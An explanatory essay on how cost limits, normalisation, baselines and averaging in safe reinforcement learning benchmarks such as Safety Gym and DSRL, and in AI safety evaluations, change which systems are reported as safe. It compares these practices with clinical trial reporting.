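# How the choice of cost thresholds and baselines shapes reported safety improvements in AI

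## What makes up a claim that an AI system has become safer?

To claim that an AI system has become safer, researchers measure its harmful behaviour and compare it with that of an older system, a rival method or a group of people. They make such claims about new language models, new training methods and driverless cars. The size of the reported improvement depends partly on the systems and partly on four choices the researchers make: the measure of harm, the level of harm they allow, the baseline (the system, method or group they compare with) and the conditions of the test.

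The measure of harm determines which events are counted. For a language model, it might be the share of answers that a human reader, or a second model acting as judge, considers dangerous. This measure leaves out over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The allowed level of harm determines whether a result is classed as safe or unsafe. Many papers set no such level and report only the change from a baseline, so the claimed improvement depends on the choice of baseline.

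Test conditions cover everything else about how the number was produced: which questions were used, how many, in what format, and who scored the answers. They can matter a good deal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that a model scoring 90% on a test of social bias can score 99% on the same questions when the tester removes the multiple-choice options. The two formats need different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole procedure and is not evidence of a change in the model.

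### The cost limit in safe reinforcement learning

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning write the level allowed into the problem itself, which makes that field a good place to start. Reinforcement learning trains an agent (a simulated robot, say) by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records when the agent does something unsafe. The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step *t* the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. It then receives a reward *r* and a cost *c*, and the surroundings move to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. The task is to find the policy that solves

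$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

The objective is to maximise the expected reward over an episode while keeping the expected cumulative cost at or below the limit *d*. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over many episodes, and *T* is the last step of an episode.

The designer has to choose *d*, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move through cluttered spaces, and proposed the constrained form as the standard for the field. They call the limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that someone fixes before training begins. Their software reports the costs, but they leave the limit to "the human designer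 of the system". By default the cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for any other step, so *d* is the highest average number of unsafe steps per episode that the designer will accept. They set it at 25 in their own experiments.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons for setting a limit on cost instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. The first is that a designer cannot tell beforehand which penalty will produce the desired degree of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The second is that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense, and the limit represents this point. The first argument is strong, but the second holds only if the designer has set the limit *d* at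 the actual saturation point, and it is hard to say how to determine that point for a simulated robot brushing against simulated obstacles.

Research on safe reinforcement learning still defines safety by a cost threshold. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) calls a policy safe if its expected cost is below the threshold, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the threshold to be any number from zero upwards. "Safe" in this literature therefore means "within the limit that the researchers chose", which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

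What the limit permits also depends on how the formula averages and discounts costs. Because the constraint applies to an average, a policy with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth has an average cost of 20 and satisfies a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, such as a cap on the probability of a very costly episode or on the average cost of the worst episodes. In the 2023 paper on guided exploration, later costs also count less than earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an unsafe act at step 300 adds only about 0.05 to the total, compared with 1 in Safety Gym's undiscounted sum, so the same *d* can be more lenient in one paper than in another.

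### One result, several descriptions

An invented example shows how much these choices can change a claim about the same system. A developer's language model gives 8 unsafe outputs per 1,000, which falls to 4 after further training. A much older model from the same developer gave 40.

| Comparison or limit | Result for the new model |
|---|---|
| Previous model, relative reduction | 50% |
| Previous model, absolute reduction | 0.4 percentage points |
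| Older model, relative reduction | 90% |
| Limit of 5 per 1,000 | Pass |
| Limit of 3 per 1,000 | Fail |

Every line of the table is correct. The relative reduction divides the fall by the baseline's rate, (8 − 4) / 8, while the absolute reduction subtracts the new rate from the baseline's, 0.8% − 0.4%. If the rates had been 8 and 4 per million, the relative reduction would still be 50%, but a million outputs would contain 4 fewer unsafe ones instead of 4,000.

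With a limit of 5 per 1,000, the previous model fails and the new one passes, so a modest drop in the rate looks like a change from unsafe to safe. With a limit of 3 both models fail, and with a limit of 10 both pass, so a report that gave only the verdicts would show no improvement. Papers in safe reinforcement learning often divide the measured cost by the limit to get a normalised cost, which counts as safe if it is 1 or less. The new model's normalised cost is 0.8 with a limit of 5 and 1.33 with a limit of 3.

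*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a guide to reporting randomised trials, recommends giving both the relative and the absolute effect for any outcome that either happens or does not. It notes that clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. In one trial it cites as an example of good reporting, 31.9% of patients treated early died or still depended on oxygen, against 38.2% of those whose treatment was delayed, a relative reduction of 16% and an absolute reduction of 6.3 percentage points. But the absolute figure depends on how common the event was to begin with, so it transfers less well to other populations. A fall of 0.4 points on prompts that testers wrote to provoke a model is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, where the starting rate may be far lower.

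The example so far also treats the rates as exact. Suppose the developer tested each model on 1,000 outputs and counted 8 harmful outputs from the old model and 4 from the new one. If the two models were equally unsafe, a split at least this uneven would still occur in nearly two out of five tests. The 95% confidence interval for the new model's rate runs from about 1 to about 10 per 1,000, so its pass at a limit of 5 is quite uncertain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, bases its argument on this point. Given a harm rate, a sample size and a stated standard of evidence, a laboratory can work out before the test whether the result could support its intended claim.

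### Terms from clinical trials

In medicine, the primary outcome is the one measure that researchers name in advance as the test of whether a treatment worked. Hopewell and colleagues want researchers to also specify the instrument, how each participant is scored, how the group's results are summarised, and when the measurement is taken. "Depression" is too vague to be an outcome, but the proportion of patients whose score on a particular depression scale has fallen by at least half after eight weeks is precise enough. In AI testing, "unsafe output" is just as vague as "depression" until the tester specifies the prompts, the judge and the cut-off.

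A composite endpoint counts any of several different events as one outcome. Baracaldo-Santamaría, Feliciano-Alfonso and colleagues (2023) explain in *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* that researchers use them mainly because more events allow a smaller and shorter trial. The drawback is that the events normally carry equal weight. In a composite of death and hospital readmission, for example, a readmission counts as much as a death (*Composite end points and competing risks analysis*).

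Outcome switching means reporting outcomes that differ from those specified in advance, without saying so. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked published trials against their plans and counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, because there are often valid reasons for one. Hopewell and colleagues give the example of a trial in which fewer patients died than the planners had expected, too few for the trial to answer its question. The steering committee therefore added a second primary outcome that combined death with cardiovascular hospital admission, and the published paper explained what had changed and why.

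With preregistration, researchers publish a time-stamped plan of the outcomes they will measure and the analyses they will run before they know the results, so anyone can later check the paper against the plan.

### Medicine as a comparison

The best reason for comparing AI research with medicine is that public registries record the outcomes that medical researchers planned to measure in their trials. The law requires registration in the United States and elsewhere. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that it would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first participant. Outsiders can therefore measure how often papers depart from plans, and a 2015 review found 27 studies that had measured this. In AI safety evaluation, Gringras describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent". Without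 plans to check papers against, nobody knows how often AI researchers change their outcomes after seeing results. The medical figures are the closest available evidence of what researchers do when they are free to make such changes.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* says that early drug approvals took the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, then led to the demand for larger trials with plans fixed in advance. The paper places AI evaluation at an earlier stage of the same development. The parallel is fair, but the change in medicine was slower than the paper makes it sound. Thalidomide left the market in the early 1960s, some four decades before the journal editors' rule.

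AI researchers are already borrowing from medicine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, finds no AI standards for designing or reporting studies that measure how much a model helps human participants, so it refers researchers to clinical standards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the comparison condition in a study's title, partly so that readers can detect outcome switching. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) describes how manufacturers and health providers must report adverse events to a regulator after approval. Reports of race-based failures, collected in one American database of medical device incidents, led to new guidance on who should take part in testing.

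Drug trials also differ from tests of AI systems. A trial puts people at risk, so participants must consent and researchers have to justify every additional one. Trials are also expensive. Hopewell and colleagues cite a median of $21.4 million for a drug company's phase 3 trial (the large late-stage kind) and a mean of about £1.3 million for publicly funded trials in Britain. At the end of the process, a regulator can refuse the drug. The drug also stays the same, whereas developers keep updating AI systems, and the effects of a system depend on its setting. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) raises this as the main objection to the analogy. The paper still considers the comparison a useful heuristic, and points out that one can establish whether a drug or an AI system works without knowing how.

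Cost is probably the difference between AI evaluations and clinical trials that most affects reported results. Gringras, the sole author, collected 60,112 scored evaluations of six models and could put largely the same questions to every model under every condition, whereas no trial can give every treatment to every patient. Because repeating an evaluation is cheap, a researcher can show the result under many reasonable analyses instead of one, but can also try many analyses and publish the most flattering. An unreported benchmark run leaves no trace comparable to that of an unreported trial with several hundred patients.

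Training an agent takes more computing power than testing a finished model, however. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm from only three random starting points (seeds) per task. They called training on all 18 of their constrained tasks "computationally taxing" and recommended six of them to researchers with less computing power. Readers of safe reinforcement learning research therefore often have to judge a method on a few runs at a single cost limit.

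## How does the cost limit decide which learning algorithms count as safe?

Researchers test safe reinforcement learning algorithms on the same few sets of simulated tasks, but with different cost limits. On the same robot task, one paper allows an average of 10 unsafe steps per episode, another allows 25, and a third averages its results over limits of 20, 40 and 80.

The cost limit matters because the field uses it to rank algorithms. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that stays within it, and they compare rewards only among the agents that pass. With a limit of 25, an agent that averages 26 unsafe steps and does its task well therefore ranks below one that averages 24 and hardly does its task. Later benchmarks also rank agents by safety first and reward second.

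### Where the limits come from

Ray and colleagues set a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode in their Safety Gym experiments, so a policy may spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. They give no reason for choosing 25.

Four years later, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, released DSRL, a benchmark for agents that learn only from recorded episodes. It has 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium (a successor to Safety Gym), 8 from another robot simulator, Bullet-Safety-Gym, and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two. Liu and colleagues say earlier studies tested agents at a single limit, and they wanted to see how well an algorithm adapts to several. They compare their average over the limits to measures such as the area under a curve,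 which summarise a classifier's performance over many cut-offs. This is a good reason for using more than one limit, but it doesn't explain why they chose these particular values.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) then set stricter limits. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, they tested their algorithm, FISOR, on 26 of the DSRL tasks, with a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the rest. They wanted to "mimic safety-critical application scenarios", and they gave Safety-Gymnasium the higher limit because its tasks are harder. They don't name an application in which 10 unsafe steps would be acceptable but 11 would not.

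Some researchers set a limit for each task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses a limit of 5 for three tasks in which a simulated body must run without going too fast. The limit is 20 for driving a robot to a goal, 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing buttons. The limits were scaled with difficulty, which the paper describes as standard practice.

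In *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated robot hands play the piano under limits on joint movement, motor power and collisions between hands. One threshold determines when a movement or force counts as a violation, and a separate cost limit determines how much violation an episode may contain. The paper describes the thresholds as benchmark parameters chosen for controlled evaluation, which would also describe most of the limits above.

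The same limit can also be strict on one task and lenient on another, because episodes differ in length. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) reports runs in which an episode of CarGoal1 (a wheeled robot drives to a series of goals and avoids hazards) lasts 1,000 steps and an episode of BallRun lasts 100. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the FISOR limit of 10 on CarGoal1 allows 1% of steps to be unsafe, while the apparently stricter limit of 5 on BallRun allows 5%. The loosest DSRL limit on BallRun, 40, allows 40%.

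### What dividing by the limit does

Most of these papers report normalised cost, which is the cost divided by the limit, rather than raw cost. Liu and colleagues add a small constant to both the cost and the limit so that the ratio is defined when the limit is zero. The table omits that constant and is based on a policy that averages 25 unsafe steps per episode.

| Limit | Normalised cost | Verdict |
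|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | Unsafe |
| 10 | 2.50 | Unsafe |
| 20 | 1.25 | Unsafe |
| 25 | 1.00 | Safe |
| 40 | 0.63 | Safe |
| 80 | 0.31 | Safe |
| Average over 20, 40 and 80 | 0.73 | Safe |

Under the DSRL rule the policy counts as safe although it fails the strictest of the three limits. For any policy that behaves in the same way whatever the limit, with a raw cost *C*, the average works out as

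$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20}+\frac{C}{40}+\frac{C}{80}\right)=\frac{7C}{240}\approx\frac{C}{34.3}$$

The three limits therefore act as a single limit of about 34.3, their harmonic mean. This is well below their ordinary average of 46.7 because the smallest limit produces the largest ratios. For the suites with limits of 10, 20 and 40, the equivalent single limit is about 17.1.

Averaging can conceal more when an algorithm trains a separate policy for each limit, as many do. Suppose an algorithm produces policies with costs of 50, 10 and 16 at limits of 20, 40 and 80. The normalised costs are 2.5, 0.25 and 0.2, which average 0.98. The algorithm passes because the average is below 1, but a user who needed a limit of 20 would get a policy with 2.5 times the permitted cost.

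Ray and colleagues had avoided this problem by counting only the excess over the limit, max(0, *C* − *d*), when they combined tasks. Staying far below the limit on one task therefore cannot offset a violation on another. For the invented algorithm, their measure would be 30 at the strictest limit and zero at the other two.

### The same method in two published tables

Behaviour cloning helps isolate the effect of the limit because it trains a policy to imitate the recorded behaviour, safe and unsafe alike, without using the limit. Its raw cost should therefore be about the same in every paper that uses the same recordings. Yet its normalised cost on CarGoal1 is 0.33 in the DSRL table and 1.54 in the FISOR table. On CarPush1, in which the robot pushes a box, the corresponding figures are 0.36 and 1.97.

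Most of the rise comes from dividing by a smaller effective limit. The limit is 34.3 in one paper and 10 in the other, a factor of 3.43. The ratio is the same for the other suites, 17.1 to 5. That factor alone would raise 0.33 to 1.13 and 0.36 to 1.23. The rest of the rise, a factor of 1.4 on CarGoal1 and 1.6 on CarPush1, must come from differences between the two sets of runs.

Chemingui and colleagues provide a check, because they ran behaviour cloning again at DSRL's own limits. Multiplying each normalised cost by the effective limit gives the approximate number of unsafe steps per episode:

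| Source of the run | CarGoal1, normalised | CarGoal1, raw | CarPush1, normalised | CarPush1, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.33 | 11.3 | 0.36 | 12.3 |
| Chemingui and colleagues | 0.42 | 14.4 | 0.39 | 13.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1.54 | 15.4 | 1.97 | 19.7 |

On CarGoal1 the two reruns give nearly the same result, so the FISOR figure looks ordinary once the effect of the limit is removed. On CarPush1 it is still high after that adjustment. But the change of verdict doesn't depend on the reruns, because every raw cost in the table is between 10 and 20. Behaviour cloning therefore meets all three DSRL limits and fails the FISOR limit on both tasks.

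Correcting for the limit by rescaling does not work everywhere. On a MetaDrive task with an easy road and dense traffic, behaviour cloning has a normalised cost of 1.94 in the DSRL table and 1.70 in the FISOR table, although FISOR's limit is far stricter. The implied raw costs are about 33 and 8.5, and the rerun by Chemingui and colleagues gives about 5. The raw costs in the two tables differ by a larger factor than the limits do, so the normalised cost is lower under the stricter limit instead of higher. The published averages don't show whether the data, the code or chance is responsible. Rescaling someone else's table is therefore a reasonable way to see the effect of a limit, but a poor substitute for running the methods in the same experiment.

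### Methods that train towards the limit

Behaviour cloning cannot adjust to a stricter cost limit. Other algorithms are supposed to adjust, so in principle their normalised cost could stay the same when the limit falls.

A common approach uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight λ that the algorithm adjusts during training. It seeks a policy that maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

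where *J_r* is the expected reward, *J_c* the expected cost and *d* the limit. When the cost exceeds *d*, the algorithm raises λ and unsafe steps become more expensive. When the cost drops below *d*, it lowers λ and the policy can pursue reward again. If the training works, the cost settles near *d*, wherever the researchers have put it.

BCQ-Lag applies this idea to recorded data. Its normalised cost on CarGoal1 is 0.78 in the DSRL table and 2.76 in the FISOR table. If its raw cost had fallen in proportion to the limit, the normalised cost would have stayed near 0.78. If its raw cost had not changed, the normalised cost would have been about 2.67. The result is therefore roughly what we would expect if the limit had no effect on BCQ-Lag, though differences between runs could hide a modest response. On CarPush2, its normalised cost rose from 1.38 to 2.78, less than the 4.7 expected from an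 unchanged raw cost, so it may have partly adapted there.

A count over all 17 robot tasks in both papers gives a broader view. Besides behaviour cloning and BCQ-Lag, the papers share three methods. CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, COptiDICE reweights the recorded data, and CDT is a transformer that takes a target cost and a target reward as inputs.

| Method | Tasks counted safe at DSRL's limits | Tasks counted safe at FISOR's limits |
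|---|---|---|
| CDT | 9 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| CPQ | 7 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| COptiDICE | 6 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| BCQ-Lag | 3 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The five methods rank in nearly the same order in both papers, but whether any of them counts as safe depends on the paper. CDT passes more than half the tasks in one and fewer than a quarter in the other.

Policies that do very little can also pass a strict limit. CPQ meets the FISOR limits on four tasks, but on three of them its reward is zero or less, on a scale where 0 is the worst return in the recorded data and 1 is the best. In one of the three, a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, so a robot that fails to run incurs no cost. CPQ's reward on that task is −1.01 and its cost is 0.

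FISOR passes all 26 tasks in its own paper, and Zheng and colleagues present it as the only method to do so. It estimates from the data which states still allow a policy to avoid every future violation. In those states it seeks reward using only actions that keep the agent within them, and in all other states it tries to make violations as small as possible. It aims for no violations at all, whereas the other methods aim to hold an average cost below a limit. The paper acknowledges that FISOR's measured costs are still not zero. Its normalised cost of 0.89 on CarPush2 means about 8.9 unsafe steps per episode. If the limit on Safety-Gymnasium were 5, the same policies would fail three of the nine tasks from that suite.

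The claim that only FISOR is safe on every task holds at a limit of 10 but not at 5. At looser limits FISOR would still be safe, but it would no longer win on some tasks. On CarGoal1, it earns a reward of 0.49 with about 8 unsafe steps, while CDT earns 0.60 with about 31. FISOR therefore wins at a limit of 10 or 20, but the same CDT policy would win at 40. Nothing suggests that Zheng and colleagues chose 10 because their method could meet it and its rivals could not, but readers can't check this from a table that reports only one limit.

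### What happens when researchers vary the limit

The remedy is to report results over a range of limits. Zheng and colleagues did this on a small scale, with three limits in three environments. Most of the methods that constrain an average cost were highly sensitive to the limit, and in some cases a lower limit produced a higher final cost, so lowering the limit does not guarantee a safer policy. They attribute this behaviour to training in which the reward estimates, cost estimates and policy all depend on each other, so that errors in one spread to the others.

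Chemingui and colleagues ran a much larger sweep, over all 38 DSRL tasks and six settings. Their method, CAPS, suits such a sweep because it needs no retraining when the limit changes. It learns one policy that maximises reward and another that minimises cost. At each step, each policy proposes an action, and CAPS discards any action whose predicted future cost, added to the cost so far, would exceed the limit. It then chooses the remaining action with the highest predicted reward or, if none remains, the proposed action with the lowest predicted cost. The researchers built versions of CAPS on two standard offline algorithms, IQL and SAC+BC, and compared both with CDT.

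| Limit (Safety-Gymnasium / other suites) | CAPS (IQL) | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 30 / 15 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 60 / 30 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

Each entry is the number of tasks, out of 38, on which the method stayed within the limit. CAPS beats CDT in every row, which is much stronger evidence for CAPS than a win at one limit would be. However, the comparison is a little unfair to CDT at unusual limits, because CDT needs a target reward for each limit. Its creators had set these by hand only for the standard limits, so Chemingui and colleagues had to interpolate or extrapolate the rest.

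The number of tasks on which an algorithm counts as safe depends heavily on the cost limit. Doubling the limit from 10 / 5 to 20 / 10 gives CAPS (IQL) ten more safe tasks, which exceeds its seven-task lead over CDT at 10 / 5. If one paper had tested CDT at 40 / 20 and another had tested CAPS (IQL) at 10 / 5, CDT would have appeared safe on more tasks, 20 against 18, despite being the weaker method. Chemingui and colleagues call their results at the tightest setting reasonable because the benchmark's designers had higher limits in mind. That is a fair comment on the benchmark, but it also means that the results depend partly on the benchmark's limits.

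The IQL version of CAPS leads the other version by three tasks at the tightest setting and trails it by two at the loosest. Differences this small, from three seeds, could easily be chance. But the gap shrinks and then reverses fairly steadily down the table, which makes a real effect more plausible than any single row would.

The sweep also shows that DSRL's usual averaging over three cost limits can credit a method with more safe tasks than it achieves at any one of them. The headline result for CAPS (IQL) is 34 safe tasks out of 38 on the average, but the counts at the individual limits are 28, 33 and 33. The averaged counts for the other two methods, 30 for SAC+BC and 19 for CDT, fall between their single-limit counts.

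### Should the limit depend on the task?

Some researchers scale limits to a task's difficulty so that the benchmark can separate good algorithms from bad ones, which it can't do if every algorithm passes or every algorithm fails. If the obstacles in one task are so dense that no known method gets below 30, every method will fail a limit of 10, and the pass/fail results won't show which methods are better.

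In the results of Li and colleagues, changing the cost limit would change which algorithms count as safe and which one ranks first. Their algorithm, PbCRL, infers what counts as safe from comparisons between pairs of episodes and from labels that mark each episode as safe or unsafe. On the box-pushing task, with a limit of 35, it reaches a cost of 34.86 and a return of 3.20. PPO-BT has a higher return, 4.09, but ranks below PbCRL because its cost of 41.85 is over the limit. With a limit of 42, both policies would be safe and PPO-BT would rank first. With Safety Gym's limit of 25, both would be unsafe. RLSF, with a cost of 20.05 and a return of 1.07, would then be the only safe method of the three that learn from such feedback.

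This rescores finished policies. With a limit of 42 or 25, the researchers would have trained different policies, and PbCRL might have done well at both limits. But the rescoring shows that the ranking depends on the limit of 35, and the only reason given for that number is the difficulty of the task.

Zheng and colleagues defend strictness for other reasons. Any positive limit on an average leaves some chance of a violation, which they consider unacceptable in industrial control or driving. They add that choosing a suitable limit takes engineering insight and that the best value may differ between tasks. They avoid this choice by demanding zero violations. That is attractive for training, but they still had to decide in the evaluation that 10 and 5 were close enough to zero.

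Both defences treat the limit as the experiment designer's choice, but readers take the word "safe" as a statement about harm. A limit that rises with difficulty permits more harm where harm is hardest to avoid, and few people would want a delivery robot to be allowed more collisions on a crowded pavement. Feasibility can be a legitimate basis for a limit, since environmental regulators sometimes set emission limits by what the best available equipment can achieve. But such a limit reflects what current equipment can do, and is little guide to whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

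Scaling the cost limit can also hide a finding. Xu and colleagues compared policies that control two, three and four robot hands, using the same piece of music, type of constraint and definition of cost. In the task they tested, the four-hand policies earned less reward and had more trouble reducing the cost. If a benchmark had raised the limit for each extra hand, all three might have appeared equally safe.

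A claim about safety should therefore use a limit set by a requirement outside the paper. Chemingui and colleagues give examples in arguing for adjustable limits. A crop-spraying drone has limited battery capacity, and a farm may have to obey rules on water or nitrogen that change over time. The researcher doesn't choose these limits, and an algorithm either meets them or does not. But Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS on DSRL tasks, which have no such requirement. For tasks like these, papers should report a curve of reward and cost over many limits, without a verdict on whether the algorithm is safe.

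### How drug trials choose a comparable number

Medicine has a similar problem in non-inferiority trials. Researchers use these when a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take than an established one and they want to show that it is not much worse. They have to say how much worse would be tolerable, and this figure is the non-inferiority margin. It is the one-sided relative of an equivalence margin, the difference small enough for two systems to count as the same. If *p* is the rate of bad outcomes and Δ the margin, the trial succeeds only when the upper end of the confidence interval for

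$$p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{established}}$$

lies below Δ. Suppose the new drug has 1 more bad outcome per 100 patients than the old one, with an interval from 0.5 fewer to 2.5 more. With a margin of 3 the trial succeeds, and with a margin of 2 it fails. A generous margin can therefore manufacture a success, just as a generous cost limit can.

The difference is how the number is chosen. The US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to derive this margin in two steps. First, they use earlier trials to make a cautious estimate of the established drug's effect compared with a placebo. If the drug prevented 6 bad outcomes per 100 patients, with an interval from 4 to 8, the cautious estimate is 4. A margin above 4 would be useless, because a new drug no better than a placebo might pass. Then they choose a smaller margin on clinical grounds, often one that preserves at least half of the established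 drug's effect, which here would mean a margin of at most 2.

Although guidance exists for choosing a margin, reviews of published non-inferiority trials have found many papers that state one without justifying it. Even so, a reader of a drug trial knows what a justification would look like and can ask for one.

The first step carries over well to safe reinforcement learning, where the counterpart of a placebo is an agent with no safety mechanism. Ray and colleagues trained such agents without regard to costs, then divided each algorithm's excess over the cost limit by the unprotected agent's excess. Averaged over 18 tasks, two Lagrangian methods had about 2% to 3% of that excess left, while another algorithm, CPO, had 59%. These figures still depend on the limit of 25, but they show how much each method improved on an agent with no protection.

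A limit that an agent meets without any safety mechanism is too loose to test much. Behaviour cloning on CarGoal1 has a cost of roughly 11 to 15, below all three DSRL limits, so passing those limits is weak evidence that the safety part of an algorithm did anything. It is still some evidence, because algorithms that seek more reward than the recorded behaviour earned often have higher costs. CPQ, for example, earns twice the reward of behaviour cloning on this task and fails with a normalised cost of 1.42. But behaviour cloning's low cost is a better argument for the FISOR limit of 10 than the general appeal to safety-critical applications.

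The second step does not transfer well to simulated driving. Doctors and patients can say how many extra strokes they would accept for a drug with fewer side effects, but there is no similar basis for deciding how many times a simulated car may enter a painted circle, because entering it has no real consequences.

Drug trials also compare the margin with the end of a confidence interval, whereas safe reinforcement learning papers usually compare the limit with an average. This difference matters especially for Lagrangian methods because they steer the cost towards the limit. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a version of the Lagrangian method that knew the true costs finished with a cost of 20.70 on a task with a limit of 20, and 38.25 on a task with a limit of 40. The usual rule counts it as unsafe on the first task and safe on the second, although it finished close to the limit on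 both.

PbCRL's average cost is below the limit on all six robot tasks in that paper. If the spreads printed beside the averages are standard deviations over the five seeds, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is above the limit on all six, so the rule for drug trials would not count PbCRL as shown to be safe on any of them. By the same test, RLSF would pass on five, though the paper criticises it as too conservative because it earns the lowest returns.

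## Which costs are counted, and does the ranking depend on it?

Researchers who agree on a cost limit must still decide which costs to compare with it. They can count unsafe steps taken by the finished policy or during the whole training run, and they can judge a policy by its average episode or its worst ones. These choices often change which algorithm looks safer.

### Safety Gym's three measures

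Ray and colleagues recommended three measures for Safety Gym. The return, *J_r*, is the average reward per episode. The constraint violation, *M*, is the part of the average cost per episode, *J_c*, that lies above the limit *d*. The cost rate, ρ, is the average cost per step over the entire training run.

$$M=\max(0,\ J_c-d)\qquad\qquad \rho=\frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total steps during training}}$$

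An unsafe step costs 1 whichever hazard caused it, so neither cost measure distinguishes between kinds of hazard.

To average over tasks of different difficulty, they divided each measure by its value for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. PPO therefore scores 1 on everything. TRPO ignores costs too. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add an adjustable penalty to these two algorithms, and CPO (constrained policy optimization) recalculates its penalty at every update. The averages over 18 tasks were:

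| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods under the rule that any agent over the cost limit ranks below any agent within it. Achiam and colleagues reported the opposite when they introduced CPO in 2017. The order of the two Lagrangian methods depends on the cost measure, since TRPO-Lagrangian has the smaller violation but PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

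CPO can rank ahead of PPO-Lagrangian if the score trades return against violation. Suppose the score is the return minus *w* times the violation, where *w* is the weight given to violations. CPO's return is higher by 0.784 − 0.24 = 0.544, and its violation is larger by 0.593 − 0.026 = 0.567. CPO therefore scores higher whenever *w* is below 0.544 / 0.567, or about 0.96.

When *w* is 1, PPO scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a robot that earns nothing and never exceeds the limit. Anyone who would rather switch the robot off than run PPO without protection therefore has a *w* above 1, and should prefer PPO-Lagrangian to CPO. At exactly 1, PPO-Lagrangian is only slightly ahead, 0.214 to 0.191.

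When all five algorithms are compared, TRPO has the highest score for *w* below about 0.58, CPO between 0.58 and 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian above that. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built on operations research problems, ranks algorithms in a similar way, by the share of the range of weights over which each one scores highest. In Safety Gym, if the weights on return and violation add up to 1, TRPO-Lagrangian would score highest over about 56% of the range, TRPO over 37% and CPO over 8%. But this method treats every weight as equally plausible, and it gives more than a third of the range to TRPO, which ignores safety altogether.

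The average over 18 tasks also combines results that differ greatly by robot. CPO beats PPO-Lagrangian at weights below about 2.2 for Point, the simplest robot, 1.2 for the wheeled Car and 0.5 for the four-legged Doggo. On the Point tasks, CPO gets as much reward as PPO with about a third of PPO's excess cost, which some designers might accept. On the Doggo tasks, CPO's violation is 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's, even though PPO is trained without a safety constraint.

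### How much violation still counts as compliance

Strictly speaking, PPO-Lagrangian's violation of 0.026 is a failure too. Ray and colleagues ask for an average violation of zero "or within noise of zero". The allowance for noise is reasonable because *M* cannot be negative, so even a method that hits the limit exactly on average will show a small violation if some of its runs finish slightly over it. But they don't say how large the noise may be. With a tolerance of 0.02, TRPO-Lagrangian would pass and PPO-Lagrangian would fail.

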